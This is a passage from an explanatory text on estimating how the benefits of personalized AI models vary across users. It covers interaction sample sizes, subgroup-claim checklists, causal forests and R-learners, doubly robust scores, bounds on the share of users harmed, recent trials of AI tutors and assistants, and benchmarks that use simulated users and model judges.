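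√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now divide the users equally into heavy users and beginners. The interaction is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other, so it involves four means, each based on N/4 users. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The estimated interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as high. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the average effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many users.

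The figure of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. Gelman (2023) defends this ratio as a reasonable default for a treatment with a fairly stable effect, and works out other cases. The table applies the formulas to an average gain of 4 points and a standard deviation of 20. With these values, a study needs 784 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the average gain.

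| Heavy users' gain | Beginners' gain | Difference | Users needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 12,544 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 3,136 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 784 |
| 12 | −4 | 16 | 196 |

A strong crossover, as in the last row, is easier to detect than the average effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases its recommended sample sizes on whether an effect reverses, disappears or only shrinks in the second group. A small trial can therefore test whether a feature is very good for one group and bad for another, but not whether it is somewhat better for one.

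The ratio stays the same if each user tries both versions several times, because the difference between the average effects in two halves of the sample still has twice the standard error of the overall average.

### Why significant differences are too large

Suppose the developer runs the trial with 784 users, and the true gains are 5 and 3 points. The trial has only about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference between the groups. A significant estimate would also be misleadingly large, because the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points and only estimates of at least 5.6 points are significant. Gelman's simulation implies that the significant estimates would average about 6.9 points, more than three times the true difference of 2.

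This exaggeration comes from selecting results for their size. EBCTCG gives an example from ISIS-1, an earlier heart attack trial of the drug atenolol. The drug reduced deaths in the first two days by 30% overall, but by 71% among people born under Leo. In an analysis of the first week, the only sign with a significant benefit was Scorpio.

Gelman advises reporting interactions with their uncertainty, rather than ignoring them or assuming they are zero, and not expecting a single trial to settle them. Shrinkage works for groups as it does for individual users. An independent trial in new users is a stronger check, because its estimate is not affected by the selection that may have exaggerated the group's first result.

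### Percentage points and ratios

Whether two groups differ can depend on the scale. Suppose memory reduces how often an assistant fails to complete a task, with these results:

| | Failures without memory | Failures with memory | Reduction in percentage points | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 40% | 20% | 20 | 0.5 |
| Experienced users | 10% | 5% | 5 | 0.5 |

With memory, the success rate rises from 60% to 80% for beginners and from 90% to 95% for experienced users. Beginners gain four times as many percentage points (20 versus 5), and their success rate grows by a larger ratio (1.33 versus 1.06), but the failure rate halves in both groups. Reporting only one of these comparisons can make the groups look either similar or very different.

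For a user's own decision, percentage points usually matter more than relative differences. Out of 100 tasks, memory prevents 20 failures for a beginner and five for an experienced user. The PATH (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity) statement, an expert panel's 2020 guidance on treatment effects, recommends checking both the absolute and relative scales and favors absolute differences for the same reason. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed analyses that had followed the statement. In 23 of them, researchers had grouped patients by their risk of a bad outcome and reported that the treatment effect varied. In 13 of those 23, it varied only on the absolute scale.

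This kind of variation often occurs because people who rarely fail have little room to improve. It doesn't show that memory works differently for them. A crossover, where memory reduces failures in one group and increases them in another, appears whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio.

### Learning styles and the crossover test

Personalization often rests on a matching claim, meaning that each group does best with the version designed for it. Education has a long history with one such claim, that "visual learners" should get pictures and "verbal learners" should get text. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, set out what an experiment would need to support it:

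1. Sort the students into groups by learning style.
2. Randomly assign the students in each group to one of at least two teaching methods.
3. Give everyone the same test.
4. Show that the best method for one group is not the best method for the other.

The last requirement is a crossover interaction. If visual learners score 80 with pictures and 60 with text, and verbal learners score 70 with pictures and 65 with text, the interaction is large but everyone should get pictures.

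Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people have preferences about how they learn, but almost none that teaching to those preferences helps. In a literature of several thousand articles, they found only one experiment on learning styles in education that might meet their standard. In that experiment, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg and colleagues, students did better on two of three kinds of assessment when the teaching matched their strongest ability. But Sternberg's team based the comparison on about a third of the 324 students, left out outliers without explaining why, and did not report the average raw scores.

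Several well-designed experiments had found no benefit from matching teaching to learning styles. Massa and Mayer gave students a computer-based electronics lesson with help screens that used either text or diagrams. They tried almost 20 ways of measuring whether someone was a visual or verbal learner, and none predicted which help screens would work better for that person. Pashler and colleagues concluded that schools had no adequate basis for using learning-style tests, though they added that many versions of the idea remained untested.

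Supporters of learning styles had two main replies. In ASCD's *Responding to the Research* (2010), Harvey Silver and Matthew Perini argued that the review covered only one use of learning styles. They preferred to teach every class in a variety of styles and used learning-style tests to start conversations about learning. That may be good teaching, but it gives every student the same mixture, so it doesn't support matching instruction to each student's style.

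Sternberg objected to the standard of evidence. Pashler, Bjork and colleagues defended randomized trials in *Comment on Sternberg's Review of Zhang* (2015). Sternberg replied that other methods could also show that styles are useful in teaching, such as checking whether a student's style helps predict grades after accounting for ability. But if students who like pictures get better grades however they are taught, style predicts grades without helping a teacher decide whom to teach differently.

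Later research has mostly not filled the gap. AFT's *Does Tailoring Instruction to “Learning Styles” Help Students Learn?* found three interpretable studies since 2008 that claimed support for tailoring, two of which had only 9 to 11 people per group. Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) summarizes an analysis of 17 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). Tests of matching instruction to learning styles showed an average benefit of only 0.04 standard deviations. Studies that correlated styles with achievement found an average correlation of 0.24, but often confused learning styles with learning strategies.

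A separate meta-analysis of 21 experiments, with 1,712 participants, found a larger average benefit from matching, about 0.3 standard deviations. However, matching can have an average benefit without a crossover, even if the same method is better for both groups. In one of the experiments, the auditory method beat the visual method by about 2 standard deviations among auditory learners and about 1.5 among visual learners. Matching therefore helped the auditory learners by 2 and harmed the visual learners by 1.5, for an average gain of about 0.25.

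Matching helped at least two groups on only 26% of the outcome measures in that meta-analysis. If neither the method nor the match made any difference, chance would produce two positive results about a quarter of the time. Expectation may also explain some of the benefit. When researchers told students a false learning style, the students did better with material that matched it, but matching their measured style made no difference.

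An assistant that asks whether users prefer diagrams or text has completed only the first of the four steps. To find out whether the preference should guide the assistant's explanations, the developer has to randomize the format within each preference group and give everyone the same test afterward.

### When groups should get different versions

A feature that helps everyone, even by different amounts, is worth giving to everyone unless it has drawbacks, such as its price, the time needed to set up a profile, or the loss of privacy. The table shows the best policy for different patterns of benefit, with drawbacks measured in the same points as benefits.

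| Heavy users' gain | Beginners' gain | Best policy if memory is free | Best policy if it costs each user 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +3 | Everyone | Everyone |
| +6 | +1 | Everyone | Heavy users only |
| +4 | 0 | Either everyone or heavy users only | Heavy users only |
| +4 | −3 | Heavy users only | Heavy users only |

Only the last row has a crossover before costs. In the second row, subtracting the cost creates one, because beginners gain 1 point but lose 2 to the cost. Pashler and colleagues accept a similar exception to their rule, agreeing that sorting people might be worthwhile if a method helps one group and does nothing for the other.

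To sort users, the developer must collect information about them and maintain two versions of the assistant, and will still put some users in the wrong group. If users can easily switch memory off, it may be better to let them choose.

### A checklist for claims about groups

Medical researchers judge subgroup claims with a set of questions called ICEMAN, the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes five core questions for randomized trials: whether the researchers predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, whether a test of the interaction makes chance an unlikely explanation, whether the researchers tested only a few possible differences, and whether they avoided arbitrary cutoffs. Selby and colleagues rate credibility from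 very low to high, and no single answer decides the rating.

The PATH statement also recommends caution in looking for differences in treatment effect between groups when a trial finds no overall effect. In Selby and colleagues' review, twelve analyses looked for these differences in such trials. Eleven claimed to have found them, but the reviewers considered only three of those claims credible.

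PATH also recommends combining characteristics instead of testing them one at a time, since each person belongs to many groups. A young beginner who uses the assistant heavily would otherwise get three separate and possibly conflicting predictions. The simplest method is to predict how each user would do without the feature, divide users into quarters by that prediction, and compare the effect across the quarters. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* used this approach in a stroke trial. Selby and colleagues found that such analyses were credible much more often than searches through many characteristics, 87% against 32%. ("Predicting which users will benefit" discusses groups found by machine learning.)

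In METR's follow-up trial with software developers, the estimated time savings from AI were 18% for developers returning from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. These two estimates alone are not enough to conclude that returning developers benefit more.

| Question | Answer for the METR results |
|---|---|
| Is there a prediction of the direction? | Either direction would be easy to explain afterward. Returning developers may have had more practice, but new recruits may have had more suitable tasks. |
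| Does earlier evidence support it? | No. The first trial had no second group to compare. |
| Did the researchers test only a few differences? | This split counts as strong evidence only if it was one of very few. |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs? | Yes. A developer either took part in the first trial or did not. |
| Does a test make chance unlikely? | No. The published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.3. |
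| Do the groups differ on both scales? | The estimates do. On a two-hour task, AI would save 22 minutes in one group and 5 in the other. |
| Would the difference change a decision? | Not on time alone, because the best estimate for both groups is that AI saves time. |
| Have new data confirmed it? | The follow-up is the first comparison of these two groups. |

Returning developers gained a further 15% reduction in task time relative to new recruits, with an interval from 37% shorter to 16% longer. The interval includes no difference, so the claim has low credibility, though the trial doesn't show that the groups benefit equally. Even a clear difference could have come from the tasks that developers held back rather than from their experience.

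### Harm hidden in an average

Strict standards for subgroup claims can lead researchers to miss harm to a minority of users, because a good average can hide it. If memory improves satisfaction by 3 points for 90% of users and lowers it by 12 for the other 10%, the average gain is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 12 = 1.5 points. Readers who saw only that average would think the feature was a modest success.

*The Tip of the Iceberg* argues that something similar has happened in intensive care. Trials there have mostly found no benefit, probably in part because they combined patients who benefited from a treatment with others who didn't or who were harmed. By contrast, testing breast tumors for the protein HER2 identified patients whom the drug trastuzumab could help. That subgroup had a biological basis, unlike subgroups defined by star sign.

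Developers can apply the same principle by naming in advance a few groups that the assistant could plausibly harm. For an assistant with memory, these might include people with delusions, because the assistant could keep returning to a false belief. They might also include very lonely people, who could become more attached to the assistant. Each group needs an outcome that would reveal that harm, such as a change in the strength of the belief or in time spent with other people.

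An ordinary trial will contain too few of these users. If a group makes up 10% of a 784-person trial, it has about 78 members, 39 with memory and 39 without. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the trial has only about a 26% chance of detecting a loss of 6 points in that group. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 350 members, so the developer would have to recruit extra people from the group.

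The standard of proof can also be lower for harm than for benefit. A false alarm may lead the developer to add an unnecessary warning or run another study, while a missed harm continues as long as the feature is on. A developer could decide in advance to investigate any planned group whose interval includes a serious loss, even if the result isn't significant. In a group of 78, the interval extends about 9 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would still be consistent with a loss of about 9 points.

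## Predicting which users will benefit

Comparing heavy users with beginners uses only one characteristic. A developer may have dozens, such as each user's occupation, language, past use and answers to a sign-up survey, and can use them all to train a model that predicts how much a user will gain. The model estimates a conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among users who share the same recorded characteristics.

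A model that predicts how much each user will gain from a personalized assistant is harder to check than most predictive models, because a user's actual gain can't be observed. The gain is the difference between the user's outcomes with and without the assistant, and the data contain only one of the two.

### What randomization supplies

Suppose a developer turns an assistant's memory on for a random half of its users and later asks everyone for a satisfaction score from 0 to 100. Let W be 1 for users with memory and 0 for the others, and let X stand for the characteristics that the developer recorded before the trial. Because a coin toss decided who got memory, users with the same characteristics x differ between the two halves only by chance. The CATE is therefore a difference between two averages of observed scores:

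τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

Here μ₁(x) is the mean score of users with characteristics x who had memory, and μ₀(x) is the mean score of those who did not.

Randomization also tells the developer each user's probability of getting memory, here π = 0.5. In data from ordinary use, the developer would have to estimate this probability, and ignoring it can badly distort the result. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) describes a study of phone calls that urged people to vote, in which some people were more likely to get a call than others. A simple comparison of almost 1.9 million people suggests that a call raised turnout by 4 percentage points. Correcting for the unequal chances reduced the estimate to less than 1 point.

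### Good predictions of scores, bad predictions of gains

The most obvious method is to train one model on the users with memory and another on the users without it, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. Statisticians call this a T-learner, because it uses two models. Each model is trained to predict scores accurately, which doesn't guarantee that the difference between them is accurate.

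Suppose beginners average 60 without memory and 62 with it, and the two models predict 63 without memory and 60 with it. Both predictions are within 3 points of the truth, which is good on a 100-point scale, but subtracting them gives a loss of 3 points instead of a gain of 2. Scores vary mostly for reasons unrelated to memory, such as how generous a user is with ratings, so a model can predict scores well and still get the much smaller effect of memory wrong.

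Separate models can even make the benefit appear to differ between users when it doesn't. Models with many inputs usually shrink their estimates toward zero, which reduces overfitting, and Nie and Wager point out that two models may do this by different amounts. Suppose satisfaction rises by 10 points per year of experience, with or without memory. A model trained on 9,000 users without memory might estimate 9 points a year, while a model trained on only 1,000 users with memory might estimate 6. Subtracting the first estimate from the second would make the benefit of memory appear to fall by 3 points with each year of experience, although memory helps everyone equally.

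### Fitting the difference itself

Nie and Wager propose the R-learner, which fits the difference directly. It starts from m(x), the mean score of all users with characteristics x, whichever version they had. A share π of them had memory, so m(x) = μ₀(x) + πτ(x). A single user's score is Y = μ₀(X) + Wτ(X) + ε, where ε is everything particular to that user or occasion. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

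Y − m(X) = (W − π)τ(X) + ε

The baseline μ₀ has dropped out, leaving an equation in which the only unknown pattern is the effect. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a model m̂ to predict scores from users' characteristics, ignoring which version they had.
2. Subtract each user's predicted score from their actual score. The prediction must come from a copy of m̂ trained without that user's data.
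3. Find the function τ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ [(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − π)τ(Xᵢ)]² + a penalty for complexity

For example, two similar users might both have a predicted score of 62. The user with memory scored 70, which is 8 points above the prediction. W − π is 0.5 for this user, so an effect of 16 would fit exactly. The user without memory scored 58, which is 4 points below the prediction. Here W − π is −0.5, so an effect of 8 would fit exactly. The single effect that best fits both users is 12, which is also the difference between their scores.

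The precaution in the second step is called cross-fitting. The developer divides the users into perhaps five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. Otherwise m̂ could partly fit a user's own score, including the effect of memory on it, leaving too little to explain in the third step.

The penalty now applies to the pattern of gains rather than to two separate patterns of scores. If the data contain little information about who gains more, the model can predict nearly the same gain for everyone.

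### Causal forests

Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed a method that finds groups of similar users automatically. A causal forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree divides users with yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have more than a year of experience, until it has sorted them into small groups called leaves. In one version, the steps are:

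1. Draw a random sample of users and split it in half.
2. Use the first half to choose the questions, preferring those that make the estimated effect of memory differ most between the resulting groups.
3. Sort the second half with the same questions. In each leaf, subtract the mean score without memory from the mean score with it.
4. Repeat this for a few thousand trees. To predict a new user's gain, find that user's leaf in every tree and average the effects.

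Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it uses each person's outcome either to choose the questions or to estimate the effects, but not both. A question may look promising only by luck, as star signs did in the aspirin trial, and estimates made from the same outcomes would reflect that luck too. Each user helps to choose the questions in some trees and to estimate the effects in others, so splitting the sample wastes less data than it would with a single tree.

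Many newer versions use the trees only to measure how similar users are. The weight αᵢ(x) reflects how often user i lands in the same leaf as someone with characteristics x. As *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) explains, the forest then solves the R-learner's equation with these weights:

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − π)(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − π)²

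With equal weights, this formula gives the 12 points for the two users above.

Honest splitting has a disadvantage in small trials. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that it requires large samples, and cites simulations of a randomized trial in which forests without it did better.

### A noisy estimate for every user

To check any of these models, the developer needs something to compare its predictions with. The doubly robust score serves this purpose. It is a very noisy estimate of one user's gain that is correct on average:

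Γᵢ = μ̂₁(Xᵢ) − μ̂₀(Xᵢ) + [(Wᵢ − π) / (π(1 − π))] × [Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)]

The first two terms are the user's predicted scores with and without memory, and their difference is a first estimate of the gain. The last bracket is the user's actual score minus the predicted score for the version they had. The fraction in front of it is a weight, equal to +2 for users with memory and −2 for users without it when π = 0.5.

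Suppose the models predict a score of 64 with memory and 60 without it. A user who had memory and scored 70 gets 4 + 2 × 6 = 16. A similar user who had no memory and scored 63 gets 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. Neither figure means much alone, but their average, 7, is the difference between the two users' scores.

The correction works even when the predictions are bad. If μ̂₁ is 5 points too high for everyone, the first guess is also 5 points too high. Users with memory then score 5 points below their predictions on average. They are half of all users and each has a weight of 2, so the correction averages −5 across all users and removes the error. The method is called "doubly robust" because the average is right if either the predicted scores or the treatment probabilities are right. In a trial the developer has the true probabilities, so the doubly robust scores are unbiased as long as each user's predictions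 come from other people's data.

Good predictions still reduce noise. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) also gives a simpler score that uses no predictions. For the same two users, the simpler scores would be +140 and −126, which also average 7 points but vary far more.

### Checking the model on held-out users

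The developer must check the model's predictions on users whose data was not used to train it. In a trial of 4,000 users, for example, the developer could train the model on 2,000, freeze it, and use it to predict the gains of the other 2,000.

In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) recommend treating the frozen model as a proxy that may be biased and noisy. They sort the held-out people by predicted gain, divide them into groups and measure the average effect in each group. The table shows invented results for five groups of 400 users.

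| Group, by predicted gain | Mean predicted gain | Measured gain | Measured gain in this group and all those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 10 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Second | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Lowest fifth | −2 | 1 | 4.0 |

The measured gains follow the predicted order but are closer together. A calibration test quantifies this by fitting a straight line to the measured gains as a function of the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means that gains vary as much as the model predicts, and a slope of 0 means that its predictions are useless for telling users apart. The slope here is 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.95 if satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The predictions therefore reflect real variation between users but overstate it almost twofold.

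These results depend on which users fall in each half, and a developer could keep splitting the data until the results looked good. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random splits and report the median estimate, p-value and confidence interval, adjusted for the extra uncertainty. They also compare the characteristics of users in the top and bottom groups, which shows what kind of user the model predicts will benefit.

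Yadlowsky and colleagues check the ranking without dividing users into groups. For any share u of users, they take the average effect among the top-ranked share and subtract the average effect among everyone:

TOC(u) = average effect in the top share u − average effect overall

In the example, TOC(0.2) is 7 − 4 = 3 points, and TOC(u) falls to zero when u reaches 1. The area under this curve, the AUTOC, is about 1.8 points. A ranking unrelated to users' gains would have an AUTOC of zero. The Qini coefficient is a similar area that gives more weight to larger shares of users. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the AUTOC was better at detecting variation confined to a tenth of the population, and the Qini coefficient was better when effects varied across most of it.

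AUTOC can be near zero because users all gain about equally or because the model ranked them badly. The measure works for any ranking, so a developer can also test whether a complicated model does better than giving priority to the least satisfied users. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant variation in benefit in two large trials of blood pressure treatment, but found robust evidence of it in a large marketing trial.

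### Turning memory on only for predicted gainers

The developer in the example might now turn memory off for the lowest fifth, whose predicted gain is −2. That would be a mistake, because these users' measured gain is +1. The value of a rule is the average outcome if everyone follows it. Measured from a baseline of no memory for anyone, the three options are:

| Rule | Average gain over all users |
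|---|---|
| Memory for everyone | (7 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 4.0 |
| Memory for users with a positive predicted gain | (7 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 0) / 5 = 3.8 |
| Memory for a random 80% | 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2 |

The rule does 0.6 points better than giving memory to the same share of users at random. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) calls this difference the population average prescriptive effect. The difference shows that the model has useful information about users, but not that anyone should go without memory. That decision requires comparing the rule with giving everyone memory, and the rule does 0.2 points worse, with an interval from 1.0 worse to 0.6 better.

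Calibration would have prevented the mistake. If the developer shrinks the predictions toward the average gain of 4 by the measured slope, the prediction for the lowest fifth becomes 4 + 0.53 × (−2 − 4) = 0.8, so everyone gets memory under the rule.

The ranking would be valuable if a developer could provide memory to only some users. If the limit were a fifth of users, choosing those ranked highest would produce an average gain of 7 points among them, compared with 4 points from choosing at random.

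If a trial is too small to set aside half the data, researchers can also use cross-fitting for the rule. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* extends its methods to this case, where the same experiment is used both to learn and to evaluate a rule.

### How many users a helpful feature may harm

A model could pass all these tests and still recommend the worse version to some users. A CATE is the average effect for users with the same recorded characteristics, and those users may respond in opposite ways.

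Suppose 60% of users complete a task with the generic assistant and 65% complete it with the personalized one. These rates do not determine how many users the personalized assistant harmed, meaning those who failed with it but would have succeeded with the generic one. Each column of the table describes 100 users who would produce these rates.

| | Nobody harmed | Results with the two versions unrelated | As many harmed as possible |
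|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed with both | 60 | 39 | 25 |
| Succeed only with the personalized version | 5 | 26 | 40 |
| Succeed only with the generic version | 0 | 21 | 35 |
| Succeed with neither | 35 | 14 | 0 |

The share harmed can't be larger than the 60% who succeed with the generic version or the 35% who fail with the personalized one. In general, with success rates p₀ and p₁,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

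which here gives a range from 0 to 35%. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these limits are the tightest possible when researchers have only the two success rates. A larger trial would measure the rates more precisely, but the range would stay just as wide.

Recorded user characteristics can narrow the range for the share of users harmed. Suppose half the users are beginners, whose success rate rises from 30% to 45% with personalization, and half are experienced users, whose rate falls from 90% to 85%. The overall rates are still 60% and 65%. Among beginners, between 0% and 30% are harmed. Among experienced users, at least 5% are harmed, because their success rate fell by that much, and at most 15%, because only 15% fail with the personalized version. Averaging the two groups gives a range of 2.5% to 22.5% for all users.

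The best rule based on users' experience gives beginners the personalized version and experienced users the generic one, which raises the success rate to 67.5%. Even so, up to 30% of beginners and 10% of experienced users, or 20% of all users, might have succeeded only with the version they didn't get. Kallus shows that it is always possible that the best rule harms nobody, but the data can almost never confirm this.

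Assumptions can narrow the range further. If personalization never turns a success into a failure, the share harmed is zero, but that assumes what we are trying to measure. A weaker assumption is that users who succeed with one version are at least as likely as others to succeed with the other, since some people are better at the task. The share harmed is then at most 0.60 × 0.35 = 21%, the figure in the middle column. Repeated trials in which each user alternates between versions provide evidence instead, although they measure harm to a user's average result over many tasks, not on a single task.

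### Problems with data from assistants

User characteristics taken from chat logs are safe to use only if the logs date from before the trial. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment that compared chatbots with and without a relational persona. The researchers grouped users by what they seemed to want in their first session, such as completing a task or socializing, but the persona could already have influenced them by then. The researchers found no significant differences between the two conditions in how common each kind of intent was, which is reassuring but not conclusive. If a warm persona drew 50 lonely users into socializing and put 50 others off it, the proportions would match even though the groups contained different people. The first message is a safer choice because users write it before they see any reply.

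Developers also change assistants during trials. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy changed the tutor to open by default instead of only when a student clicked on it. A model trained on data from before that date might predict which students would seek out a tutor rather than which would benefit from one that opens by default.

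A trial that randomizes new users every week can deal with this by comparing users only with others from the same week. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026), an evaluation of a US employment program, trained a separate causal forest for each week's participants and then combined the predictions. That evaluation had more than 23,000 participants; a smaller trial could instead train one forest for each major version of the assistant.

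Text is hard to use as an input because software usually turns a message into hundreds or thousands of numbers. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a limit on how fast any method can learn a smooth pattern with d inputs from N users. If the pattern has two bounded derivatives, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than N^(−2/(4 + d)). At that rate, halving the error takes 8 times as many users with two inputs and 4,096 times as many with twenty. Real patterns may be simpler than the worst case, but predicting from conversations requires either a very large trial or a short summary of each conversation.

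Using participants' text to predict their scores is safer than using it to predict their gains. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) uses a language model to predict participants' outcomes under each treatment from what they wrote before the trial. The analysis then corrects these predictions with the actual outcomes, much as the doubly robust score does, so bad predictions add noise but no bias.

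Using characteristics such as ethnicity, health or income to predict who will benefit raises a different problem, because people would get different versions of a product based on those characteristics. *Actionable Insights from Observational Data* (2026), a study of advanced classes in schools, used demographic data to adjust for who enrolled, but mainly used students' academic backgrounds to predict who would benefit. A randomized trial doesn't need that adjustment, so the developer can leave sensitive characteristics out of the model and use them afterward to check whether the rule works worse for some groups. Leaving them out may not remove their influence, since occupation or writing style can reveal them.

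Most trials of assistants are too small to predict which users will benefit. Aktary, Lalani and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Forests in Practice*, applied a causal forest to a Canadian trial of food coupons with 263 people and detected no variation in the coupons' effect. They then simulated trials in which the effect on a 100-point diet score differed by 5 points between people with more and less education. The forest had a 40% chance of detecting this difference with 263 people and needed 1,050 for an 80% chance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial with nine conditions that recruited 2,539 people, but only 981 finished, or about 109 per condition.

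### Who has gained from AI tools

Several recent trials conflict on which users gained most. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 640 Kenyan business owners received either a standard business guide or an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4. The researchers could not detect an average effect. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with the mentor, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Owners with strong and weak businesses received similar advice from the mentor, but they chose different parts of it and carried them out differently.

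The pattern was different at the online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) divided the company's customer service agents into fifths by their earlier performance. Access to an AI assistant shortened the time they took to identify a customer's problem by 6.4%, 10.4%, 10.9%, 7.1% and 3.9%, from the first fifth to the last. The middle groups gained most on this measure, but total chat length fell mainly among weaker agents.

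Both experiments tested access to an AI tool, not personalization. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated one kind of personalization in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery from evidence such as serious attempts at a problem and the quality of their conversations with the tutor, then chose the next problem's difficulty.

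On a written exam without any AI, the 770 students in the analysis scored 0.15 standard deviations higher with the personalized order. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations (p = 0.012), while students with some Python experience gained 0.008 (p = 0.94). Students reported their experience in a survey before the course, so personalization could not have changed who was in each group. Grouping students by the quality of their conversations could have biased the comparison, because personalization improved that quality.

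The evidence that beginners gain more is weaker than these two p-values suggest. Chung and colleagues also tested the interaction and describe the results as consistent. The published figures for the two groups imply a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.48. The comparison comes from a single trial and was not tested on new students. It gives no reason to withhold personalization from experienced students, since their estimated gain is close to zero and not negative.

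Another recent trial did not find a difference of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), an AI platform raised British students' science scores by about two to three marks. The gain differed by 0.57 marks between disadvantaged students and others, but the interval, from −2.25 to 3.39, includes differences as large as the average gain.

Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, tested whether causal forests could predict whose depression would improve more with feedback than without it. The trial, which did not involve a language model, compared tailored, standard and no feedback among 946 adults in Germany whose answers to an online questionnaire suggested at least moderate depression. The tailored feedback took account of each person's symptoms and treatment preferences.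 The researchers trained the forests on half the participants and tested their predictions on the other half.

The predictions could not rank people by how much feedback would help them. For tailored feedback, the AUTOC was 0.06 points on a 27-point depression scale, with an interval from −1.21 to 1.33, and giving feedback only to the people with the best predictions did not noticeably change the average result. Tailored feedback seemed to help people in the second most favorable quarter of predictions, but if the ranking were real, it should have helped people in the most favorable quarter at least as much. The comparison of tailored feedback with no feedback included only 633 people, and about half of them were used for testing, so useful differences may still exist.

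A stronger test checks the predictions in a second experiment. *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing* trained a causal forest on one randomized experiment comparing two wordings of a message to retirement savers, then checked the forest's predictions on another. A developer could similarly train a model on a spring trial of the assistant's memory and test it in the autumn on newly randomized users. If the assistant has changed between trials, the second trial also shows whether the predictions still hold for the new version.

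## Using simulated users and model judges in place of people

Measuring an average effect in a trial can take hundreds of users, and predicting who benefits may take thousands. Many researchers therefore replace people with language models. One model plays the user, and another scores the assistant's answers. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalization from a major 2025 conference on language technology. Eighteen used datasets of synthetic users and 17 used model judges, but only two included a study with real end users.

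The main reason to use simulated users and model judges is that they cost less than people. PRISM-X paid 530 people £12 an hour for sessions averaging 52 minutes, about £5,500 in total, and the researchers first had to find them again after two years. Developers can rerun a simulation after every change to the assistant.

### A persona, a conversation and a score

*PersonaLens* (2025) is a typical benchmark, with 1,500 user profiles and 111 tasks. A profile might describe a vegetarian who likes quiet restaurants. A language model plays this person and asks the assistant to book a table. A model judge then rates how well the assistant tailored its answers, from 1 to 4, and the benchmark counts completed tasks.

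Other benchmarks, such as *LongMemEval* (2024), test memory by asking about facts scattered through a long chat history. The assistant must find a fact, combine facts from several conversations, reason about dates, notice when information has changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that memory systems typically score between 68% and 85%, and points out that every correct answer is something the user literally said.

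PersonaMem, introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), adds preferences that change over time. It has 20 personas, more than 180 chat histories and about 6,000 questions, which test whether a model can recall facts, track changes and give replies that suit the user's current profile. The latest version, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), uses personas inferred from more than a million actions by 200 real social media users.

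Like OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT's memory, these scores don't measure whether the user benefits. Using more of a profile can make an answer worse. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who once mentioned enjoying a lively home full of guests and now wants to buy something for a moody cat. Models tend to work the stored preference into the answer, although it has nothing to do with the cat.

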